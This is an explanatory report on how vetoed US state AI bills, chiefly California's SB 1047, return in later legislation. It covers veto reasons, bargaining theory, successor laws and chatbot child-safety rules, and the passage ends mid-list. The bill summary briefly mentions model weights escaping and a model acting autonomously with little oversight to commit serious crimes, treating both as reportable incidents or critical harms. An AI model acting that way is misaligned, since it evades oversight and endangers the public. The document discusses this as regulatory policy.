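# Forecasting how vetoed frontier AI bills change and spread across legislatures

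## What did the vetoed California bill contain, and why was it vetoed?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted parts of it, while other parts disappeared. In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies for proposals that would revive some of what he had rejected (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

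A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a law applies, commonly 10^26. Developers can estimate their model's training computation before training starts, which makes it convenient for a law, but it is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is.

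A governor vetoes a bill by returning it to the legislature unsigned, usually with a message giving reasons. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which takes 54 of the Assembly's 80 members and 27 of the Senate's 40. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the bill's final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. The Senate vote was large enough for an override, but the Assembly vote was six short.

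A California governor can strike individual sums from a spending bill but must accept or reject any other bill whole. The veto of SB 1047 was therefore not a judgment on each of its parts, and legislatures do treat such parts separately. In 2026 Connecticut enacted whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers without the risk assessments, incident reports or audits that other states had attached to them, as Brennen (2026) reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Forecasts are best made about a bill's individual provisions, meaning each duty, power or definition, because anyone can check whether a 72-hour reporting duty came back, while people can disagree about whether "SB 1047 came back".

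### The provisions

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contained these main provisions:

- The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model (adjusting it with additional data), if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.
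- Before training, a developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, which later laws call a safety framework, and then follow it and publish it with limited redactions.
- A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- A developer had to be able to shut down promptly the training of a model and all copies under its own control.
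- From 2026, a developer had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance.
- A developer had to report a safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it.
- Developers could not silence or punish employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner.
- Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough computation to train a covered model, and assess whether they meant to train one.
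- A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations and guidance that the state's Government Operations Agency would issue under the law.
- A consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature funded the work.
- The attorney general could sue for court orders, damages and civil penalties.

A key term in the bill, "critical harm", covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered the same levels of casualties or damage caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

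The theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or a model acting on its own without a user's request, counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm occurred. Whistleblower protection was broader than the rest of the bill, covering contractors, unpaid advisors, and warnings about models below the thresholds.

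The bill capped penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, those caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

### What amendments removed before passage

The bill that reached Newsom differed considerably from the one Wiener had introduced. The March 2024 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), would have created a state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. An early text on LegiPlex also contained a "limited duty exemption", which would have freed a developer from most duties if it could rule out, with a reasonable margin for safety, that a model had hazardous capabilities. Developers without the exemption would have had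 to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

The Senate passed an early version of the bill 32–1. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed dropping the exemption, putting the division under a five-member board, and requiring third-party audits from 2028 (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024).

The largest round of changes came on August 15. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists them. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and moved its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. He removed the penalty of perjury and a rule that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices. He also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk, and removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion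 as remedies a court could order. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which protected people who adapt freely downloadable models, dates from the same day.

Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. The bill had required a developer to provide reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and the change instead required it to take the care that a reasonable person would take, a standard courts have applied for centuries. According to a Brookings analysis, the net result was probably less rigor in safety and more legal certainty.

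Some changes strengthened the bill. Audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, the state's rules for auditors became binding, and developers had to publish their protocols as well as submit them to the state. Most of the August changes addressed industry complaints, but they did not win the bill wider support, and the Senate's final vote was much closer than its first. Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and the pricing rule before the bill reached the governor, so his veto message contains no judgment on them, and a forecaster who lists provisions only from the final text would miss them.

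### The governor's reasons and the replies

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". But he objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate and to the evidence behind the bill.

Governor Newsom first objected to the bill's focus on large, expensive models. The key question, he wrote, was whether a threshold should depend on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. Supporters saw the narrow scope as an advantage. In June, the Assembly committee's analysts had cited the $100 million threshold as a main reason the requirements were "not onerous". Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill,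 replied that catastrophic risk comes from the most capable future models, so regulation should target those.

The bill's text partly supports Newsom on this point. The Government Operations Agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year from 2027, but the statute fixed the $100 million floor, adjusting it only for inflation. A dangerous model that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it. Fixing this would have meant regulating smaller companies too, which few of the bill's opponents wanted.

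Newsom then argued that a law on large models alone could give the public "a false sense of security". Supporters mostly doubted that he meant it. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier, and thought he would have been more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill. Mowshowitz also quoted Michael Cohen, who said the state could have started with rules for big models and extended them later. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said this input would have been welcome while there was still time for changes. These replies don't rule out a false sense of security, but Newsom offered no evidence that the bill would create one, and a law with a gap is worse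 than no law only if it makes people less careful.

His third objection was that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it therefore applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. A small model may help run an electrical grid, for example, while a large one answers customer-service questions. Mowshowitz replied that the bill restricted no functions and was concerned with whether a model was safe to release. He argued that a sufficiently capable general model can serve almost any purpose after release, and that once its weights are public the developer can't control what people do with it. He also expected rules on uses to be a heavier burden, citing the policy writer Dean Ball's complaint that California already made would-be state contractors document all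 their uses of generative AI.

The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. The risk that an AI system treats job applicants unfairly depends largely on where an employer uses it, while the risk that it helps someone build a biological weapon depends much more on the model's capabilities. SB 1047 was about the second kind of harm, where the supporters' argument is stronger.

Newsom's last objection was about evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He cited guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and risk analyses by his own agencies as examples of the right approach. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", saying that leading AI experts had helped craft it. His office noted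 the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers. The bill's text is a better answer to Newsom than these endorsements, which are not the kind of analysis he had asked for. It required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with the federal institute's guidance, and the yearly revision of its compute thresholds to reflect the scientific literature.

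A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Data alone cannot settle how much evidence is enough, because the answer depends on which of those mistakes a lawmaker fears more. Newsom chose to gather more evidence. On the day of the veto, he named the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and two other experts to help develop "responsible guardrails" and ordered agencies to widen their assessments of catastrophic risks, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

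The veto message addresses few of the bill's provisions, which may be its most useful feature for a forecast by provision. Newsom criticized the thresholds. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable, which favors the protocol and some kind of penalty. He raised no specific objection to audits, the shutdown requirement, incident reports, whistleblower protection or customer checks. A reader in October 2024 could have used the message to make a fairly confident guess about the protocol, but would have had almost no basis for one about the shutdown requirement.

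How much the stated reasons drove the decision is also uncertain. Mowshowitz suspected that the cause was worry about the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that a veto may have seemed safer because so many industry voices were calling the bill dangerous and no one could be sure of its effects. General hostility to AI regulation is a poor explanation, since Newsom signed 18 other AI bills that September, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Even if the stated reasons were a pretext, they have some predictive value, because the sponsor of a successor bill, such as California's SB 53 of 2025, can see which objections the governor has made in public and would find awkward to abandon.

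### Learning from more than one veto

SB 1047 appears to be the only frontier AI safety bill that a US governor had vetoed by early December 2026. One case is too few to establish a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Most other frontier bills never reached a governor. Brennen counted only a handful of new ones in 2026, and by July only one, in Illinois, was close to becoming law.

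Vetoes of other technology bills provide more cases to compare. In 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill on "high-risk" AI in fields such as employment and health care, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users about possible errors. She objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach" that ignored context, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Her objection is similar to Newsom's complaint that the California bill didn't consider how AI systems are used.

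Colorado offers a small test of whether redrafting a vetoed bill helps. In 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower version of a social-media bill he had vetoed the year before, but he again vetoed a driverless-truck bill that had barely changed, as TSS Colorado reported in *Seven signings, five vetoes and one clearer pattern* (2026).

A count of vetoes also misses the bills that governors stop without one. In 2024 a veto threat ended Connecticut's broad AI bill, according to MultiState. After a second failure, the state passed a narrower bill in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine. Fortune (2026) described a wider retreat by state lawmakers from broad AI bills that governors had vetoed or derailed. Sponsors who expect a veto trim their bills or drop them, so recorded vetoes come disproportionately from sponsors who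 misjudged the governor or chose to go ahead anyway. A forecaster's sample therefore also needs to include stalled bills and removed provisions. These comparisons with SB 1047 are imperfect because a law on high-risk AI binds every employer or hospital that uses such a system, while SB 1047 would have applied mainly to a few very large developers.

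## How often do vetoed bills come back, and in what form?

California legislators often bring back vetoed bills, but there seems to be no published figure for the share that later become law, which forecasters would most like to know. The closest figure is in *Zombie bills*, published in 2025 by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. It found that at least 80 of the more than 2,000 bills introduced that year were similar or identical to bills that Governor Newsom or an earlier governor had vetoed. Prominent labor groups supported about a quarter of these bills, and business groups backed almost as many.

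### What the California counts measure

CalMatters identified the 80 bills from the legislature's bill analyses, so it missed any bill whose analysis didn't mention an earlier veto. The true number is probably higher. The count also leaves out dozens of returning bills that had died before reaching a governor. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, where most failed bills died that way.

The 80 returning bills made up roughly 4 percent of everything introduced in 2025. Dividing them by the 189 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 gives 42 percent, but that isn't the share of vetoed bills that return. The 80 include descendants of vetoes from many earlier years, and two new bills can descend from a single veto. Some of the bills vetoed in 2024 may also have returned in 2026, too late for the count. Measuring the return rate would require following each of the 189 bills for a fixed period, such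 as two years.

There is limited information about what happens to bills after a veto. CalMatters reported in October 2025 that Newsom had vetoed 123 of the 917 bills that reached him that year, or 13.4 percent, and that six of the 123 were new versions of bills he had vetoed before. One would have made it easier for farmworkers to win compensation for heat-related illness, and another would have let community colleges offer nursing degrees. Newsom called both "nearly identical" to the earlier versions and gave the same reasons for vetoing them.

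Newsom vetoed only six of the 80 returning bills again, but some of the other 74 never reached him. A bill on visiting relatives in health care facilities during pandemics, for example, did not get a hearing when it returned. Others could wait for the second year of the legislative session.

In 2025, Newsom signed at least one returning bill, which protects foreign workers from exploitation by labor contractors. Its author, Assemblymember Ash Kalra, said he had narrowed it to farmworkers to address the governor's concerns, and that the effort had taken seven years. CalMatters counted six repeat vetoes but gave no total for returning bills that were signed, and mentioned Kalra's bill only as an example, so these figures can't be used to calculate a success rate.

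The general veto rate is a rough guide to how likely a returning bill is to be vetoed once it reaches the governor. Newsom's rate was 15.7 percent in 2024 and under 8 percent in 2021. Governors across the country vetoed 4.4 percent of the bills they received in the 2025–2026 sessions, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Its figure for California, 3.31 percent, looks low because it is a share of all bills introduced. An unchanged bill is presumably more likely to be vetoed than the average bill, and a redraft that the governor's staff helped write is presumably less likely, but none of these figures separates unchanged bills from redrafts.

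California's legislature can override vetoes, but it last did so in 1979. CalMatters found that of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024, 170 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds, enough to override. SB 1047 was one of the exceptions. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, attributed the lack of overrides to party loyalty and self-protection, since an angry governor can veto more bills, especially those of members who voted against him.

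California's experience with redrafts is a poor guide to states where the legislature often overrides vetoes, because sponsors there can sometimes ignore the governor's objections. Kentucky's legislature needs only a simple majority to override, and it has reversed almost every veto by Governor Andy Beshear. In Kansas, the Republican supermajority overrode about two-thirds of Governor Laura Kelly's vetoes.

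### Bargaining with a governor

Where overrides are rare, a sponsor who wants a law has to write a bill that the governor will sign. Political scientists call this veto bargaining. The standard work on it, Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), is about US presidents, but the logic also applies to governors.

The basic model places policies on a line, with higher numbers for stricter rules. Suppose the status quo is at 0, the governor's ideal is 4 and the legislature's ideal is 10. Each side prefers whichever outcome is closer to its ideal. A veto leaves the status quo in place, so the governor compares each bill with 0, which is 4 points from his ideal. He vetoes a bill at 10, which is 6 points away, but signs a bill at 7, which is 3 points away, although he would prefer a weaker one. The strictest bill he would sign is just under 8.

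If legislators knew all of this, they would pass a bill just under 8 the first time, and the governor would sign it. In Cameron's account, vetoes happen largely because legislators are unsure what the governor will accept. A governor whose ideal is g will sign a stricter bill at x if x − g < g, or x < 2g. A veto of a bill at 10 therefore suggests that his ideal is below 5. If he then signs a bill at 7, his ideal must be above 3.5.

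This uncertainty can give sponsors a reason to start with a stricter bill if they are confident of a second chance. Suppose legislators think the governor's ideal is equally likely to be 4 or 6. A bill just under 8 would become law in either case, a gain of about 8 points. A bill at 10 would become law only if the governor's ideal is 6, for an average gain of 5. But if there is a probability q that legislators can return with the weaker bill after a veto, the expected gain from starting at 10 rises to 5 + 4q, which is more than 8 when q is above 0.75.

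The governor can take advantage of this. If his ideal is 6, he prefers a bill at 10 to no bill, but he would prefer a bill at 8 to either. Signing the first bill brings policy 2 points closer to his ideal, while the second would bring it 4 points closer. If he thinks the chance of a second bill is better than even, he does better to veto the first. Legislators therefore can't be sure whether he vetoed a bill because he found it unacceptable or because he wanted better terms. A veto message helps by naming the provisions he dislikes, but he would also write one if he were bluffing.

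The theory predicts that a vetoed bill will return in a form closer to what the governor wants. Chris Micheli, a veteran Sacramento lobbyist, likewise told CalMatters that legislators usually try to address the concerns in the veto message. But they can misjudge what will satisfy the governor. In 2024 State Senator Caroline Menjivar secured $5 million for a bill that would have required public high schools to provide condoms. Newsom vetoed it anyway, writing that one-time funding did not adequately address his concern about cost.

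Some governors can bargain over changes to a bill without vetoing it. New York's governor often signs a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, and Virginia's can return a bill with proposed amendments. California has neither practice, so once a bill reaches the governor's desk, more of the bargaining has to happen through vetoes and new bills.

### Bills written for an audience

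Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty offered a different explanation in *The Politics of Blame* (2001). In their model, voters watch the bargaining and use it to judge the president. Congress may then send him a popular bill because it expects him to veto it and look out of step with the public. Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval ratings tended to fall after vetoes, as the model predicts.

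If sponsors want the veto itself, concessions would defeat the purpose. Their bill should come back unchanged or stricter while the issue is popular, and disappear once the public loses interest. A forecaster can therefore test the two theories by comparing the new bill with the provisions the governor criticized.

California's returning bills include examples that fit each theory. Kalra's narrower labor bill looks like bargaining. Newsom has vetoed "substantially similar" bills on diversity audits of his appointees six times in a row, which is hard to explain as bargaining. But Democrats control the California legislature and have little to gain from embarrassing a Democratic governor. They more likely want to show a union or advocacy group that they tried. The political scientist Thad Kousser has suggested that legislators are also sometimes happy to let the governor kill a bill so that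 they don't have to vote against it.

Sponsors can also wait for a new governor. In 2025 Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry brought back a bill on driverless trucks that Newsom had vetoed twice. She narrowed it from a ban on all driverless trucks above 10,001 pounds to a ban on using them to deliver goods directly to homes and businesses. This was a concession, but supporters also said they would keep bringing the bill back until Newsom or his successor signed it. A redraft can have more than one motive, which limits what a single example can show.

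### Virginia's bill on high-risk AI

Virginia's House Bill 2094 would have regulated AI systems used to make important decisions about people in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Companies that developed or used these systems would have had to guard against unlawful discrimination (Levi and Ridgway, 2025, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*). Companies that used them would also have had to assess risks, tell people that AI was involved and let them appeal adverse decisions. The bill passed the Senate 21–19 and the House 51–47 (IAPP, *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*).

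Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed Virginia's HB2094 on March 24, 2025. He said he supported responsible governance of AI, but he called the bill's framework "burdensome" and argued that it would hold back innovation and hurt Virginia's businesses, according to Steptoe's *Virginia high risk AI bill vetoed*. The House sustained the veto on April 2, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025).

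Youngkin could have proposed amendments instead of vetoing the bill. He proposed amendments to 160 bills that year and vetoed 157, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2025). That he chose a veto suggests he objected to the whole approach and saw no small change that would fix it. A veto in California is weaker evidence of such an objection, because the governor there cannot propose amendments instead.

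Democrats then won the governorship in November 2025, which removed the person who had blocked the bill. In the bargaining model, the governor's ideal had probably moved closer to the legislature's, so the sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, had less reason to compromise. She still planned to do so. That month, she told the law firm Fisher Phillips that she would bring back a version limited to health care, according to its article *Virginia lawmaker reveals plan to regulate AI in healthcare*. She cited federal threats to block state AI laws. She also said she had worked with chambers of commerce on requirements that seemed too onerous, including audits, which too few people were qualified to perform.

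On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia stood to lose more than $800 million. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, said that an AI bill now had to avoid conflicting with the state's consumer data law, costing the state much money or putting the broadband funds at risk. Virginia's legislators dropped most of the session's AI bills or postponed them to 2027, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026).

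No bill from that session is clearly the narrower version of HB 2094 that Maldonado had described. She did introduce the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 668* (2026), but it would have restricted therapists' use of AI, whereas HB 2094 dealt with discrimination in important decisions. HB 668 also died, according to VPAP's *HB668* (2026). State Senator Saddam Salim's bill on health insurers' use of AI was closer to HB 2094's subject, but Hayes's committee postponed it.

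The federal order may not be the whole explanation. Salim told the Virginia news site Cardinal News that his colleagues were using it as a "smoke screen" for excessive caution (*AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly*, 2026). Hayes himself told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound. Whichever explanation is right, a forecaster who had treated Youngkin as the only obstacle would have given a successor bill far too high a probability of passing.

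The session did produce one small step toward outside checks on AI. A new law requires a state commission to study independent organizations that would verify the safety of AI models and report by November 1, 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly hot topic bills*. The study at least addresses the shortage of auditors that Maldonado had described.

### California's bill on children's chatbots

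California's AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversations. Companion chatbots are AI systems that can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. The bill would also have allowed private lawsuits (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*).

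Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. He agreed with its purpose but argued that its broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. He had just signed a milder bill, SB 243, which required companies to have procedures for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors that they were talking to a machine. In his veto message, which the California Legislature's *AB 1064* analysis reproduces, he promised to build on that law and "develop a bill next year". This was an unusually strong signal that a successor would come, and it indicated what that bill should look like.

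After the veto, the bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* that it would "strengthen the bill" and try to get it through the legislature quickly in 2026. A week after the veto, it filed a ballot initiative, a proposed law that goes directly to voters and that the governor can't veto. The initiative reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. It added independent safety audits and a ban on selling children's data, according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

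A credible ballot initiative changes the bargaining because a veto no longer guarantees the status quo. Suppose voters have an even chance of adopting a measure at 10. Without a new bill, the governor whose ideal is 4 faces equal chances of an outcome 4 or 6 points from his ideal, for an average of 5. He should then sign any bill below 9, whereas his limit without the initiative was 8. AI companies that dislike the measure have a similar reason to accept a compromise.

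OpenAI first filed a competing measure in December 2025. It resembled SB 243, and critics accused OpenAI of trying to thwart stronger protections, according to CalMatters (2026). On January 9 the two sides agreed to combine their proposals, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reported. The merged text, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), covered alerts to parents when a child expressed an intent to self-harm, published safety policies, independent audits and enforcement by the attorney general.

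A joint letter from other advocacy groups, Common Cause's *Concerns Parents and Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in California law. Legislators would also have needed a two-thirds vote to change it, and one critic told LAist that this could make stronger rules difficult or impossible. The backers needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November ballot but halted the effort in favor of legislation moving through the capitol.

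Two bills took up the subject. One was the California Legislature's *AB 2023* (2026), which Bauer-Kahan wrote with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, and the other was SB 1119, by State Senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 243. Both built on the framework in the initiative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in late June. That version replaced AB 1064's ban with a long list of duties:

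- Companies had to assess the risks to children, reduce them and publish a child safety policy.
- By default, a child could spend at most one hour on a single conversation and two hours a day with a chatbot.
- If a child's account was linked to a parent's and showed a substantial risk of harm, the company had to notify the parent within 12 hours.
- Independent auditors had to check each company every year and send their reports to the attorney general.
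- Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and children who suffered actual harm could sue.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law includes time limits, safety plans, alerts to parents and possible legal liability for companies, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

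The successor met Newsom's objection by letting children continue to use chatbots. In other respects, the June version required more of companies than AB 1064 had, including risk assessments, parental controls and yearly audits. The bargaining model represents a whole bill as one point on a line, so it can't describe this outcome well. A sponsor can concede the provision that caused the veto and gain several others in the same redraft, which is another reason to forecast provisions separately.

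It is hard to say how much the ballot campaign contributed. A successor bill would probably have appeared without it, because Newsom had promised one before anyone filed an initiative. The campaign more clearly affected the content, since the initiative introduced the audits and later bills adopted them. It may also have helped win OpenAI's support, although the company had already supported milder rules.

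### California's bill on automated management

SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have regulated how employers use automated systems to make decisions about workers. Employers would have had to notify workers and job applicants before using such a system, give another notice after a decision, and keep a list of the systems in use. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and from certain uses, such as inferring whether a worker belonged to a legally protected group.

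Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji reported that he called its notice requirements "unfocused" and objected to its "overly broad restrictions". He also said that lawmakers should see how well the state privacy agency's new regulations on automated decisions worked before passing a law.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored a successor, SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The law keeps the ban on relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. The worker must receive a written notice describing the data used and naming someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which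 relayed a CNBC report.

The notice is therefore much narrower than SB 7's. It goes to a worker who has faced discipline or dismissal, and press accounts of the law mention neither the advance notice to applicants nor the list of systems. These changes closely match Newsom's complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 947 because of its compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The redraft needed the governor's approval, which it could get without the support of the industry that had opposed the original.

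Newsom's advice to wait for the privacy agency's rules seems to have mattered less. He signed SB 947 within a year, which is little time to judge how new regulations are working. A sponsor can respond to an objection about a bill's breadth by cutting provisions, but an objection that a bill is premature may stop applying without any change to the bill. The politics had also shifted somewhat. Newsom issued an executive order in May 2026 on preparing workers for disruption from AI, and he signed SB 947 together with three other bills on technology in the workplace. "California is putting people at the center," he said in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

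In November 2025, Cease and colleagues, lawyers at Jenner & Block, correctly named SB 7 among the bills likely to come back in some form. In the same article, they expected the original chatbot initiative to qualify for the November 2026 ballot and thought a legislative compromise might be difficult. Both expectations were wrong. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their confidence.

### A starting rate for vetoed AI bills

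Two of these three vetoed bills had successors that became law within a year, but that fraction is probably too high for a base rate, because AB 1064 and SB 7 are well known partly because their successors passed. A fairer sample would include every comparable bill from the same year, whatever happened to it afterwards. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, of the privacy group EPIC, listed six major technology bills that Newsom vetoed in 2025, including AB 1064 and SB 7. The other four concerned social media companies' liability for their algorithms, the deletion of license-plate data, warnings on deepfake tools, and data centers' water use. At least two of the six, or one in three, had successors that became law by December 2026.

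The true share could be higher, depending on what counts as a successor. The deepfake bill, SB 11, would have required a warning on tools that can imitate a real person. Newsom doubted a warning would deter anyone. In September 2026 he signed a law that updated California's civil and criminal rules on impersonation to cover AI deepfakes. This law might count as a successor to SB 11 because it deals with the same harm, but someone tracking only the warning requirement would record a failure unless the new law also contained one.

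## Did California's second bill answer the governor's objections?

SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, answered only some of Governor Newsom's objections. It kept the compute threshold he had criticized and limited its main duties to companies that also had large revenues. It dropped provisions he had not objected to, including the shutdown requirement and third-party audits. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

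### The expert report

The three experts Newsom named after the veto were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their group published a draft in March 2025, invited public comments, and released the final version on June 17, according to *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

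Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state should draw on their knowledge, but outsiders must be able to check what they claim. The group made several recommendations that overlapped with SB 1047:

- Developers should disclose more about their safety practices, security and testing before release.
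- The law should protect whistleblowers, possibly including those who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law.
- Developers should have to report harmful incidents, while users could report them voluntarily. The list of reportable harms should be narrow at first.
- Outside researchers who test models in good faith should have a "safe harbor", meaning protection from lawsuits and account bans.

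Newsom had asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis", and the group interpreted "empirical" broadly to include simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They also argued that the evidence had grown since the veto. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

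Bommasani and colleagues favored policies that would produce more evidence, because the existing evidence was incomplete. That reasoning made a disclosure law easier to defend by Newsom's standard. A duty to publish test results helps people find out which models are dangerous, and a ban on releasing dangerous models requires some agreement on that first.

The group was more critical of the usual ways of deciding whom a law covers. A threshold can depend on the developer's size, the cost of training or the computation used, the model's measured capabilities, or the model's effect on society. Developers can measure capabilities only after training and social effects only after release. The group advised against using computation alone. It also cautioned against general measures of company size, since small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had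 shown.

### How the bill changed during 2025

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). At that stage the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, neither of which Newsom had criticized in his veto message.

Wiener added most of the rest of the bill on July 8, three weeks after the final expert report. The new text applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days.

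The Assembly's privacy committee then asked for more changes. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) describes the amendments that Wiener accepted for the July 16 hearing. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours if it posed an imminent threat. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, though they would not be required to have that ability. The amendments also lowered the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50, and exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

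The most important addition was a yearly third-party audit, starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance. The developer would have kept the full report and sent a summary to the attorney general within 30 days. Bennett compared developers assessing themselves to students grading their own exams. He acknowledged complaints that there were too few qualified auditors, which was why the audits would start so late. The committee approved the bill 10–0.

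Amendments on September 5 removed the audits. They were part of a long list of changes made "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), prepared for a second hearing. Other amendments that day:

- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, with lighter duties for smaller frontier developers;
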